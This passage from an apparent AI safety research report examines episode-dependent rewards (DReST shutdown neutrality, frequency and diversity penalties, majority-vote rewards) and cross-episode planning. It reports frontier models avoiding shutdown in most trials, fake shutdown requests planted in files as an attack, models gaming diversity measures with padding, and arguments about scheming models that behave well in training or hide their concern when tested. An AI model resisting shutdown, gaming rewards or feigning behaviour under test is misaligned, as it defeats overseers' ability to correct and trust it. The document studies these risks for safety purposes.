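The neutral agent steals because stealing earns it an extra dollar at either length, even though doing so lowers its expected earnings by $97. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes because they will have more money that way whether or not they go to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely.

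Thornley discusses a similar case and agrees that such reasoning fails for someone who would rather stay out of jail. A neutral agent has no preference between early and late shutdown, so its choice is consistent with its own preferences, but the user still loses $97. As a practical remedy, Thornley says people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. This works for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but it is less helpful when a single reckless act does lasting damage.

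Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. A request to shut down suggests that continuing could cause harm, so an agent that cares even moderately about people's wishes might comply without special training. Thorstad discusses experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested.

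The newer results from Biyani and colleagues partly support Thorstad. When the models could check a request's signature, most of them nearly always complied. When they couldn't, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. Much of the non-compliance therefore came from uncertainty about whether the request was genuine, which DReST does not address. But the tests used routine software tasks in which the models had little to gain by resisting, so they provide little evidence about a more capable agent with a strong reason to keep running, which is the case Thornley has in mind.

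Biyani and colleagues also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Neutrality would not protect an agent against this kind of attack, because a neutral agent will not sacrifice anything to avoid a shutdown, even a malicious one. The software around the agent would have to check who sent the request before passing it on.

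## When do these rewards destabilise learning?

Rewards that depend on other episodes change whenever the policy changes, so training can fail in ways it could not with a fixed reward. The policy may swing between behaviours without settling, or settle on one that earns the reward without being varied.

### Overreacting to the last batch

Suppose again that answers A and B are equally good and that each earns 1 minus its share of the latest batch. Suppose also that batches are large enough to ignore chance. Each update multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(η·g), where g is A's reward minus B's and η is the step size. This rule comes from maximising reward with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If 60% of a batch is A, then A earns 0.4 and B earns 0.6, so g is −0.2.

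| Updates so far | Share of A with η = 1 | Share of A with η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 17% |
| 2 | 53% | 99% |
| 3 | 51% | 1% |
| 4 | 51% | 99% |

With the small step, the policy settles at an even split. With the large step, each update overcorrects for the previous batch, until nearly every answer in a batch is the same. The average over two successive batches stays close to even, so a developer who tracked only long-run averages would miss the problem.

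In this example, the even split is stable only if η is below 4. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the step, so a designer who strengthens the penalty may need smaller steps. Delay also lowers the limit. If the rewards use shares from one batch earlier, η must be below 2, and just above that limit the policy takes about six updates to swing from one side to the other and back. A penalty that counts over many batches is less noisy than one that uses a single batch, but its counts describe an older policy.

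The DReST training of Llama-3.2-3B had some delay of this kind. Cullen and colleagues updated the model eight times during each series of 32 mini-episodes, so by the end of a series most of the counted choices came from earlier versions of the model. The updates were evidently small enough not to destabilise learning, because the model still reached a neutrality of 0.966.

PPO and GRPO discourage large changes in a single update, so a complete flip is unlikely in a large language model. Slower swings are more plausible, and most of the evidence about them comes from constrained reinforcement learning.

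### Penalty weights that lag behind costs

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on the average of some cost, such as a robot's contact with hazards. Training then maximises reward minus λ times the cost. The penalty weight λ, also called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after each batch:

new λ = max(0, λ + K·(cost − limit)).

The reward depends on the training history because λ accumulates past violations. When the cost rises above the limit, λ starts to grow, but it takes time to become large enough to bring the cost down. It keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks when the cost returns to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below that limit. Then λ shrinks and the cost climbs again.

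Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found such swings, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks in a collection called Safety Gym. They recognised the rule for λ as what engineers call integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. Their remedy is to add the other two parts of a standard PID controller, a proportional term and a derivative term:

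λ = max(0, K_P·(cost − limit) + K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)).

Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost in three successive batches is 60, 55 and 50. With only an integral term, K_I = 0.01, λ is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, so it doesn't fall as the cost falls. Adding a proportional term, K_P = 0.1, makes λ 1.10, 0.65 and 0.15. The penalty is now strong from the first batch and weakens as the cost falls. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

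In a task where a four-legged robot must press buttons, the proportional term damped the swings in cost at all four cost limits tested and kept the reward high. Stooke and colleagues also tried raising K_I to make the ordinary rule respond faster. This stopped the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot ended up earning less reward.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why making the penalty weight λ respond instantly to cost does not solve the problem. For a fixed policy, the mathematically exact choice of λ is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if it is above. A tiny change in cost can therefore switch the penalty fully on or off. Their method smooths the switch and can start penalising before the average cost reaches the limit, by giving extra weight to the costs of the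 highest-scoring runs.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for small tasks with a term that encourages randomness, the method converges if the policy's sensitivity to λ multiplied by λ's sensitivity to the policy is less than 1. The limit on η in the two-answer example is a condition of the same kind.

The general benefit of PID control is less clear. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary updates, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car must reach a goal, PID lowered the average safety cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that only the worst 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two update rules on eight tasks, with ten training runs each. Neither was consistently better, and the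 ranking depended on the cost limit.

One reason may be that PID needs more tuning, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) points out. The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues found that multiplying all rewards by 10 had the same effect as dividing every controller setting by 10. They fixed this by rescaling the cost's part of each update to match the reward's part. Training then went almost identically with rewards that differed by a factor of 100.

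Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID with a controller that continually estimates how the cost is drifting and compensates for it. They report up to 74% fewer violations. Their controller also tightens the limit gradually, starting from the policy's current cost. A designer could introduce a frequency penalty the same way, starting from the model's current frequencies and slowly moving the target towards an even split, but none of these studies tests this.

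A separate penalty weight for each state makes the swings worse, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When a neural network sets the weights, a change in the policy changes the network's training data, and the network can forget penalties for states that are still dangerous. A learned frequency penalty with its own weight for each prompt could have the same problem.

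Similar methods train language models to be helpful while keeping harmful output below a limit. Developers deploy the last model from training, so that model needs to converge, not just the average over all the models. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) therefore make a provisional update to both the policy and the penalty weights, then use the provisional values to calculate the real update. They prove that the last policy ends up near the best one. The remaining gap depends on errors in the estimates and on how closely the neural network can represent the ideal policy.

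### Critics that learned from old rewards

A critic learns from rewards that the agent has already received, so its predictions are wrong if the reward function has changed since then. Suppose a room on the left gave a novelty bonus of 0.5 when the critic last learned about it. The agent has visited that room often since, so its bonus has fallen to 0.2, while a room on the right gives 0.4. An algorithm that judges each move by the critic's prediction for the next room will keep choosing left until those predictions reflect the current bonuses.

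The error does less harm when the critic only provides a baseline, because it then shifts the advantages of all moves from a given position by the same amount. This adds noise but does not favour any move. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this problem.

With a frequency penalty, the critic can predict rewards that are too high or too low. For example, it may still predict a low reward for a behaviour that has since become rare, which slows the policy's response just as an out-of-date count does.

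In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) tried to protect the final policy from a changing bonus by training two policies. An exploration policy trains on the task reward plus the bonus. An exploitation policy learns from the exploration policy's experience but uses only the task reward, which does not change. This method, DeRL, did worse than SOFE on the largest grid in the earlier comparison.

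The researchers first tested how sensitive ordinary training is to the bonus by varying its size, from 0.01 to 100 times a standard value, and how fast it faded. With many of these settings, the ordinary agents learned much less or nothing. On a small version of the DeepSea grid, two of the three decoupled methods came close to the best possible score with almost every bonus size.

The results for harder tasks were mixed. The next table averages test scores over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the agents learned and how well they did in the end. In the Hallway tasks, the agent must walk to a goal and stay there, while the novelty bonus encourages it to keep moving. All the methods in the table use a count-based bonus, but they differ in their learning algorithm (A2C or DQN) and in whether they use separate policies.

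| Task | One policy, A2C | Two policies, A2C | Two policies, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 24 × 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal 20 squares away with 20 more beyond it | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, goal 30 squares away at the far end | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |

Schäfer and colleagues attribute the failures to the gap between the exploration and exploitation policies. In the A2C version, the exploitation policy learns from the exploration policy's experience. To correct for this, each move is weighted by its probability under the exploitation policy divided by its probability under the exploration policy. If those probabilities are 90% and 1%, the move gets a weight of 90. The weights became erratic during training, and some of the sudden drops in score occurred at the same time. Capping the weights did not help, but a penalty that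 kept the two policies similar made the scores steadier.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about critics, because the researchers did not measure the critic's errors. A bonus that is too large or fades too slowly can distract an agent even when its critic is accurate.

Decoupling also has limited use for the rewards in this report, because it suits a bonus whose only purpose is exploration. If the reward is meant to make the final policy vary its behaviour, training the exploitation policy without it removes that incentive.

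Cullen and colleagues expected the hidden choices in DReST to cause problems for critics too. They set λ (here the base of the DReST penalty) to 0.9 and used 32 mini-episodes, so the same coin in the last mini-episode can earn from 0.2 to 5.1 times its basic reward. The extremes occur only if the agent made the same choice in all 31 earlier mini-episodes. For an agent that chooses evenly, the multiplier is usually between about 0.75 and 1.34, so the critic's task gets easier as the agent becomes more neutral.

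Training was stable by the measures Cullen and colleagues report. Over five training runs, the standard deviation of neutrality on new grids was 0.008 for PPO and 0.013 for A2C. The DReST agents' usefulness varied less between runs than that of agents trained with an ordinary reward, and overtook it on new grids within 10 million steps. PPO's neutrality on the training grids was 0.80 in a run that stopped at 20 million steps and averaged 0.85 after 100 million. Runs that agree closely at the end may still have had brief swings during training, and the learning curves plot only one value per million steps for each run.

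The researchers tried more combinations of settings for PPO with DReST (48) than for PPO with the ordinary reward (18). For A2C, they tuned only the learning rate and reused the DReST settings from PPO, and training still worked. Each update used 8,192 steps of experience, enough to average over many series of mini-episodes.

Their search found that a low λ combined with a long series made training unstable and the agents less useful. With the lowest λ they considered (0.5) and the longest series (64 mini-episodes), an agent that made the same choice 63 times and then switched in the last mini-episode would have its reward multiplied by about 3 billion. A λ close to 1 or a very short series gave the agents little incentive to be neutral.

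Giving the agent its own visit counts, as SOFE does, would reveal the hidden information, but DReST depends on the agent not having those counts. A developer could instead give them only to the critic, because the critic isn't used after training.

### Small differences that GRPO enlarges

Suppose all eight answers in a rollout group are correct, and a small diversity bonus raises the reward for two of them from 1.00 to 1.01. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so the advantages are the same as in the first worked example, −0.58 for the six answers without the bonus and +1.73 for the two with it. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this matters only if the gap is about as small as the constant.

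The bonus has much less effect if one of the eight answers is wrong. If that answer earns 0, five others earn 1.00 and two earn 1.01, the advantages are −2.65, +0.37 and +0.40. The bonus now makes a difference of 0.03 between correct answers, compared with 2.31 when all eight were correct. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so the bonus gains influence even though the designer has not changed it.

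The division also magnifies chance differences. Return to the reward of 1 minus an answer's share of the group, with A the more common answer. The total push towards B in one update is the sum of the advantages of all the B answers:

| Split between A and B | Push towards B with division | Push towards B without division |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 3.87 | 0.47 |
| 6 to 2 | 3.46 | 0.75 |
| 7 to 1 | 2.65 | 0.66 |

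With division, the correction is strongest after a five-to-three split, the most even of these. A policy that already chooses A and B with equal probability produces a five-to-three split, in one direction or the other, in 44% of groups of eight. These corrections cancel on average, but they keep the policy moving around the target. A lower learning rate makes every correction smaller, but five-to-three splits still produce the strongest ones.

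The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Darling does, or to add the bonus after it, as Song and colleagues do. Larger groups reduce the noise and the weakening of pairwise bonuses that Gao and colleagues found, but require more computation.

Another option is to vary the samples without changing the reward. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, noticed that language models nearly always open a solution with one of a few words, such as "First" or "Let", although other openings work almost as well. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first word or word fragment a probability of 65% and its twentieth most likely about 0.001%. The model solved 87.7% of the problems when the researchers forced it to start with the most likely opening and 85.4% when they forced it to start with the twentieth.

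Their method picks several openings at random from the model's most likely ones and assigns each to an equal share of the answers in a group. The model then continues each answer normally. With GRPO, this raised the model's average pass@1 on four harder maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 43.8%, and its pass@8 from 55.4% to 59.7%. The method adds no diversity bonus, so GRPO has none to enlarge when it normalises rewards. It helps the model find better solutions during training, but without a bonus it gives the finished model no lasting incentive to vary its answers.

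### Length and wording that pass for variety

Diversity rewards need a measure of difference, and it may be easier for a model to raise the measured difference than to change its approach. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words that appear in either. Suppose one solution uses 40 different words and a second repeats it with padding that adds 40 new ones. Their similarity is 40/80, so the pair gets half the maximum credit for diversity although both solutions use the same method.

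Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, came across this problem when training models to write several lines of reasoning within one answer and then combine them. The lines of reasoning tended to be alike. When GPT-5-mini compared 1,156 pairs from a model trained without a diversity reward, it gave 62% of them a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. (The reward compares parts of a single answer, so it is not a population-level reward, but measuring difference is equally hard.)

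A reward based on the Jaccard similarity of whole lines of reasoning did not help. The model trained with it averaged 47.8% on maths tests, compared with 48.5% and 49.3% for two versions without a diversity reward. Qian and colleagues argue that length and word choice distorted the similarity measure. This is plausible, but they do not report whether the model padded its reasoning.

Their own method rewards the model if its lines of reasoning start with different words or word fragments. This looks even easier to game, since a model could change the first word and continue as before. The researchers acknowledge that different openings can lead to the same strategy. They limit the pressure by using the diversity reward in only two of every ten training steps.

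The model trained this way averaged 51.3%. Its median answer was 6% shorter than without the diversity reward, so it was not padding its answers. GPT-5-mini also rated its lines of reasoning as more varied in approach and mathematical technique. However, versions that compared the first two, three or four words averaged between 49.5% and 51.2%, with no clear trend, so some of the advantage of comparing only one word may be luck.

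The experiments described earlier gave more direct evidence of gaming. Models learned to exploit a count of four-word sequences and to earn novelty bonuses with nonsense or repetition.

Giving the bonus only for correct answers does not prevent padding, and counting only final answers misses differences in reasoning. A language model can judge whether strategies differ, but this takes a lot of compute, and the trained model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Developers should test the result with a different measure from the one they reward, check the length of outputs, and have people read some of them.

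### Rewards for agreeing with the majority

Some methods reward agreement among a model's answers rather than variety. They train the model on questions that come without answers. For each question, they sample several answers from the model and treat the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way, and Qian and colleagues compare their own method with it.

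Like a frequency penalty, a majority-vote reward depends on the batch, but it makes common answers more common. The next table uses the same update rule as before, with very large batches, a step size of 1 and a policy that initially answers A 55% of the time.

| Updates so far | Share of A, majority-vote reward | Share of A, frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 77% | 53% |
| 2 | 90% | 51% |
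| 3 | 96% | 51% |

The majority-vote reward turns a model's slight tendency to answer A into a consistent one. This makes the model reliable if A is correct, but if A is wrong, the model is now wrong nearly every time and its consistency makes it look confident. Smaller update steps can stop a frequency penalty from overshooting, but they only slow this process.

When the majority answer earns the reward, sampling a larger group of answers can make it more likely that a wrong answer is rewarded. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer will be the majority about 27% of the time in a group of nine, but only about 2% of the time in a group of 101. This is because the majority in a larger group is more likely to match the model's most common answer, which here is wrong. A model could even earn the full reward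 by giving the same answer, such as 0, to every question.

The method can still work well when the most common answer is usually right. Qian and colleagues report average maths scores of 37.7% for TTRL, 14.9% for an untrained model and 48.6% for GRPO with known answers. They also say TTRL surpasses the accuracy the original model could reach by majority vote. The comparison is rough because they took the TTRL results from the original paper but ran GRPO themselves.

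EVOL-RL, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues, adds a reward for novelty to try to prevent overconfident collapse. It still rewards final answers that match the majority, but it also rewards reasoning that differs from the rest of the group. The two incentives need not cancel out, because one applies to the answer and the other to how the model reached it. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qian and colleagues list a pass@1 of 20.5% for EVOL-RL and 12.1% for TTRL. For pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, the figures are 47.6% and 23.2%.

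Neither a frequency penalty nor a majority-vote reward measures whether an answer is correct. Used alone, a frequency penalty would make a wrong answer as common as a right one, so it needs a separate reward for quality. A majority-vote reward needs an outside check because agreement within the group keeps rising whether or not the model is improving. A developer can include some questions with known answers and stop training if accuracy on those begins to fall. Taking the votes from a frozen copy would prevent the model from drifting towards one answer for everything, but the model would still be rewarded for wrong answers wherever the frozen copy's majority is wrong.

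### Warning signs and remedies

| Problem | Warning sign | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaction or delay | Frequencies swing from batch to batch while their long-run average looks steady | Smaller steps, a weaker penalty, more recent counts, or a proportional term |
| Out-of-date critic | The critic's predictions stay too high as a bonus fades | Show the counts to the critic, use an algorithm without a critic, or train a separate exploration policy |
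| Rescaling in GRPO | Large advantages in groups whose answers are equally good | Leave out the division, or add the diversity bonus after it |
| Gaming the measure | The rewarded measure improves but a different measure of variety does not, or answers get longer | Reward only correct answers, and test with a separate measure |
| Rewarding agreement | Answers agree more often, but accuracy on questions with known answers does not improve | Include questions with known answers, and reward varied reasoning |

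## Can these rewards teach a model to plan across episodes?

When a reward depends on earlier episodes, a model's choices in one episode change the rewards available in later ones. Training might then favour a model that gives up reward in one episode to earn more later.

Under DReST, an agent could earn more by planning across runs if it could keep track of its choices. In a series of 32 runs with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that always picks the length it has used less earns 32.9 in total. An agent that picks the short length 16 times and then the long length 16 times earns 36.9. Its reward falls to 0.45 by the sixteenth run, then jumps to 2.32 when it switches to the long length. DReST blocks this plan by hiding the agent's earlier choices from it.

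Other rewards do not create the same incentive to plan across episodes. Under a bonus of 1/√N, the bonuses for an answer add up to the same total in any order, so choosing the answer with the highest reward each time also gives the highest total. With a batch reward, the answers in one batch do not affect the rewards in the next.

Designers usually want a model to care only about the current episode. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith, explains one reason. A model with goals that extend beyond the episode might seek high reward in training only to gain power later, and would then look better behaved than it is.

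### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the "intuitive episode", a natural unit that designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update depends on anything later. It can be much shorter, but it can also be longer than the intuitive episode.

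In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), a research agent starts each decision with a fresh context, and the training software may store one long investigation as many separate samples that look like short episodes. Before each update, the software joins these samples into a single episode so that later rewards count towards earlier decisions.

Training directly rewards only what happens within the incentivized episode, but a model may come to care about what happens beyond it. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes could learn the goal of collecting coins forever, since both goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith admits that the episode's boundary is hard to define when the longer-term goal earns more reward, perhaps because it is simpler. One commenter argued that the concept of an incentivized episode is too confused to support some of Carlsmith's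 conclusions about how likely such goals are.

### Which rewards reinforce a choice?

The answer depends on credit assignment, the rule for which rewards reinforce which actions. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself (defecting) and giving 10 points to the next day's agent (cooperating).

Suppose that the agent currently does each half the time, and that training credits each choice only with that day's reward. The average reward is 5.5, so the advantages are:

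| Today's choice | If yesterday's agent cooperated | If yesterday's agent defected | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 − 5.5 = +4.5 | 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect | 11 − 5.5 = +5.5 | 1 − 5.5 = −4.5 | +0.5 |

Training therefore pushes the agent to defect. Carlsmith wondered whether the large rewards that follow cooperation might reinforce cooperating. On average they do not, as long as the same policy makes each day's choice independently, because the reward from cooperating yesterday is then equally likely to arrive whether the agent cooperates or defects today. If training instead credited each choice with that day's and the next day's rewards, the agent would lose 1 point and gain 10 by cooperating, so training would favour cooperation.

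### What DReST and the batch methods do

Cullen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples four answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. A series of 32 runs contains eight such groups. A choice in the first group changes the rewards in later groups, but those rewards are not used in the update for that choice.

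The answer is less clear for the neural networks that Cullen and colleagues trained with PPO and A2C in grids. They used Stable-Baselines3, a software library that cuts off credit wherever the environment signals the end of an episode. They do not specify whether that signal comes after each run or only after each series. In the second case, with four-step runs, a reward ten runs after an action would keep about 9% of its weight under the PPO settings and 67% under the A2C settings.

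For the earlier tabular agents, Thornley and colleagues define the return as the sum over the whole series. The results suggest that training did not fully maximise this sum. Fully maximising it over a series of 64 runs would push agents towards a 70-to-30 split, which, as calculated earlier, earns about 1% more than an even one. That split would score 0.88 for neutrality, but the agents averaged 0.99, which corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46. However, the incentive to move away from an even split would have been weak because the gain was so small.

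| Method | What reinforces a choice | Does credit come from later episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| DReST with RLOO | The reward for that run, compared with three others | No |
| DReST with PPO or A2C | The reward for that run, and possibly for later ones | Depends on where the software ends an episode |
| GRPO with a batch reward or history bonus | The reward for that answer, compared with its group | No |
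| Team-GRPO, SetPO and polychromic objectives | The answer's contribution to its group, or the score of sets that contain it | No, only from the same batch |

The methods in the last row do teach a model to give up reward for the sake of other episodes. In the earlier example, maximising the batch's total reward led to 55% A instead of 60%. The designer intends this, and it gives the model no reason to plan ahead because the effects end with the batch. Plain GRPO slightly encourages the opposite behaviour, because an answer that lowers the other rewards in its group also lowers the group's mean, which raises the answer's own advantage.

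### An agent that plays against its past self

Cutting off credit at the end of each episode does not always stop a model from learning to plan across episodes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their scores by changing the situations they will face later. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if training can teach the learner to act on it.

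In the first of their two simple tests, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error, but it lowers the total error in the long run if the first number's usual variance is greater than 0.25.

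The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but costs 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore the future, so it passes the test by defecting.

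Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. In the second test, the learners were agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which here credited each action only with its immediate reward.

The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts or selects the learners while they train. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In the second test, the researchers scored each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval.

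With large populations, the learners now often failed both tests, although the researchers had not changed the rewards or the rule for updating each learner. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent.

### How selection favours cooperation

An obvious explanation is that the outer loop optimises reward over more steps than the learners do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval. Agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

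But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of one step. According to the researchers, an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. Selection then copies that agent, even though cooperating now did not cause the higher reward.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* works through a case with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0:

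1. One agent switches to defecting and earns 0.5.
2. Selection copies it over a second agent.
3. The second agent defects in an environment where the last move was to cooperate, so it earns 0.5. The first agent is now playing against its own defection and earns −0.5.
4. Selection replaces the first agent with a copy of the second, and the cycle repeats.

Defection therefore never spreads to the other three agents.

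A similar correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning, in the version used here, averages the immediate rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time, typically 80% to 90%. An agent on a streak of cooperation mostly earns 0 and one on a streak of defection mostly earns −0.5, so the averages make defecting look worse than it is. To get this result, the researchers had to start the agent with a false memory of losing 0.5 by defecting and with its previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

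The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever topic the system showed them, and more loyal if they already liked it. Population-based training with 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation was built so that recommendations would change users, so it shows that selection can amplify such changes but doesn't measure how large they are on real platforms.

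### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy is context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any sacrifice it makes benefits the next learner to arrive. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so a learner that helps its successor lowers its own chance of being copied.

In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. But in the news simulation, it did little to slow the changes in users and mainly made learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge and may require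 different behaviour.

Context swapping would also suit DReST poorly. If several agents took turns in the same series, half could always choose short trajectories and the other half long ones. The counts would stay roughly even, so no agent would have an incentive to randomise. It would be safer to cut off credit after each run and avoid selecting agents by their total DReST reward.

Carlsmith points out that choosing a training set-up by trial and error is itself a weak outer loop. Cullen and colleagues chose their settings for DReST with PPO using a score that weighted usefulness at 70% and neutrality at 30%. Both measures describe an agent's behaviour within a single run, so this selection did not directly reward sacrifices for later runs.

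### Language models trained across episodes

There appears to be no direct replication of these tests with language models. Related work deliberately trains language models to make use of several episodes. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a model attempts the same task several times with the full record of its earlier attempts in its context. The environment resets between attempts, but the evaluation covers all of them. A model can therefore benefit from using its first attempt to gather information, even if that attempt scores badly.

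Treating a series of attempts as one problem helps a model that must learn a new task quickly. A developer who later adds a frequency penalty may be starting with a model that already has this skill. Whether such a model would apply it to a penalty it has never seen is an open question.

### Planning or habit?

Researchers disagree about what selection across episodes would produce in a more capable model. It could produce a planner, which predicts how its choices will affect later rewards and acts on that prediction. Or it could produce habits that happened to precede high reward in the past.

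*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model is itself an optimiser. The paper argues that if such a model had an objective extending across updates, it would have a reason to perform well in training so that training did not change that objective. A model that had only learned a habit of cooperating would not have this reason.

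Selection should favour planners where conditions change often, because a planner can adapt as soon as it learns of a change, while a model with fixed habits keeps losing reward until training corrects it. But planning helps only if the model's predictions are accurate, and a planner tends to pick the actions whose value it most overestimates. In a stable environment, a simple habit can earn just as much reward.

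The experiments by Krueger and colleagues cannot settle whether these rewards can teach a model to plan across episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the REINFORCE policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, so those agents could not plan. Their cooperation shows that selection can favour sacrifice without planning. It is weak evidence about a language model, which can reason about future rewards if its training or prompt gives it the necessary information.

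Carlsmith suspects, partly on intuition, that training on month-long episodes makes goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely than training on five-minute ones, because the model gets more practice at thinking about the distant future. Even with short episodes, developers may reward actions according to how well they expect them to turn out in the long term. That could teach a model to pursue long-term results even though no update depends on those results.

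### How to test for cross-episode incentives

A developer can first check the training software by adding 1 to the reward of a later run in a recorded series and recomputing the advantages for earlier runs. If those advantages change, credit is crossing between runs. With GRPO or RLOO, the altered run should be in a different rollout group from the earlier runs, because rewards within a group always affect one another's advantages.

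This check would not detect an outer loop, so the developer should also run the whole training process, including any selection among models, on a small game. Each prompt could offer option X, worth 1 point now, or option Y, worth nothing now but 10 points in the next run. In a control version, the 10 points would go to a different model. If Y becomes more common in the main version than in the control, the process is rewarding models for giving up points in one run to gain more in the next.

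If the trained model chooses Y, the developer can test for planning by changing the rules and stating the new ones in the prompt. The developer should not train the model further during this test.

| Disposition | Y raises the next reward | Y has no later effect | Y lowers the next reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the current episode | X | X | X |
| Has a habit of choosing Y | Y | Y | Y |
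| Plans across episodes | Y | X | X |

The prompt should not tell the model to maximise its total score, or the model may plan only because it was asked to. With 400 separate sessions for each rule, a difference of 10 percentage points would be nearly three times the typical sampling error. The developer could also add a version in which an unfamiliar action brings the later gain. A model that plans could find that action, while a habit learned from option Y probably would not carry over to it.

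Choosing X every time doesn't prove that a model is unconcerned with later episodes, because a model that is concerned with them would make the same choices if it recognised the test and tried to appear unconcerned.

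## Which other safety goals could these rewards serve?

Some safety goals concern how often a model does something across many episodes. Researchers have trained language models to match a target mix of answers and to keep average harm below a limit. Using sets of answers to hedge against a mistaken reward is newer and has been tested in a few experiments. Using diversity rewards to stop many copies of a model from making the same mistake is still only an idea.

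### Matching a chosen distribution

These rewards can have targets other than an even split. In 2021 Khalifa and colleagues trained a language model whose biographies were mostly about men to write about women in a chosen share of them. Their method could combine a target for the whole collection of texts with requirements for each text.

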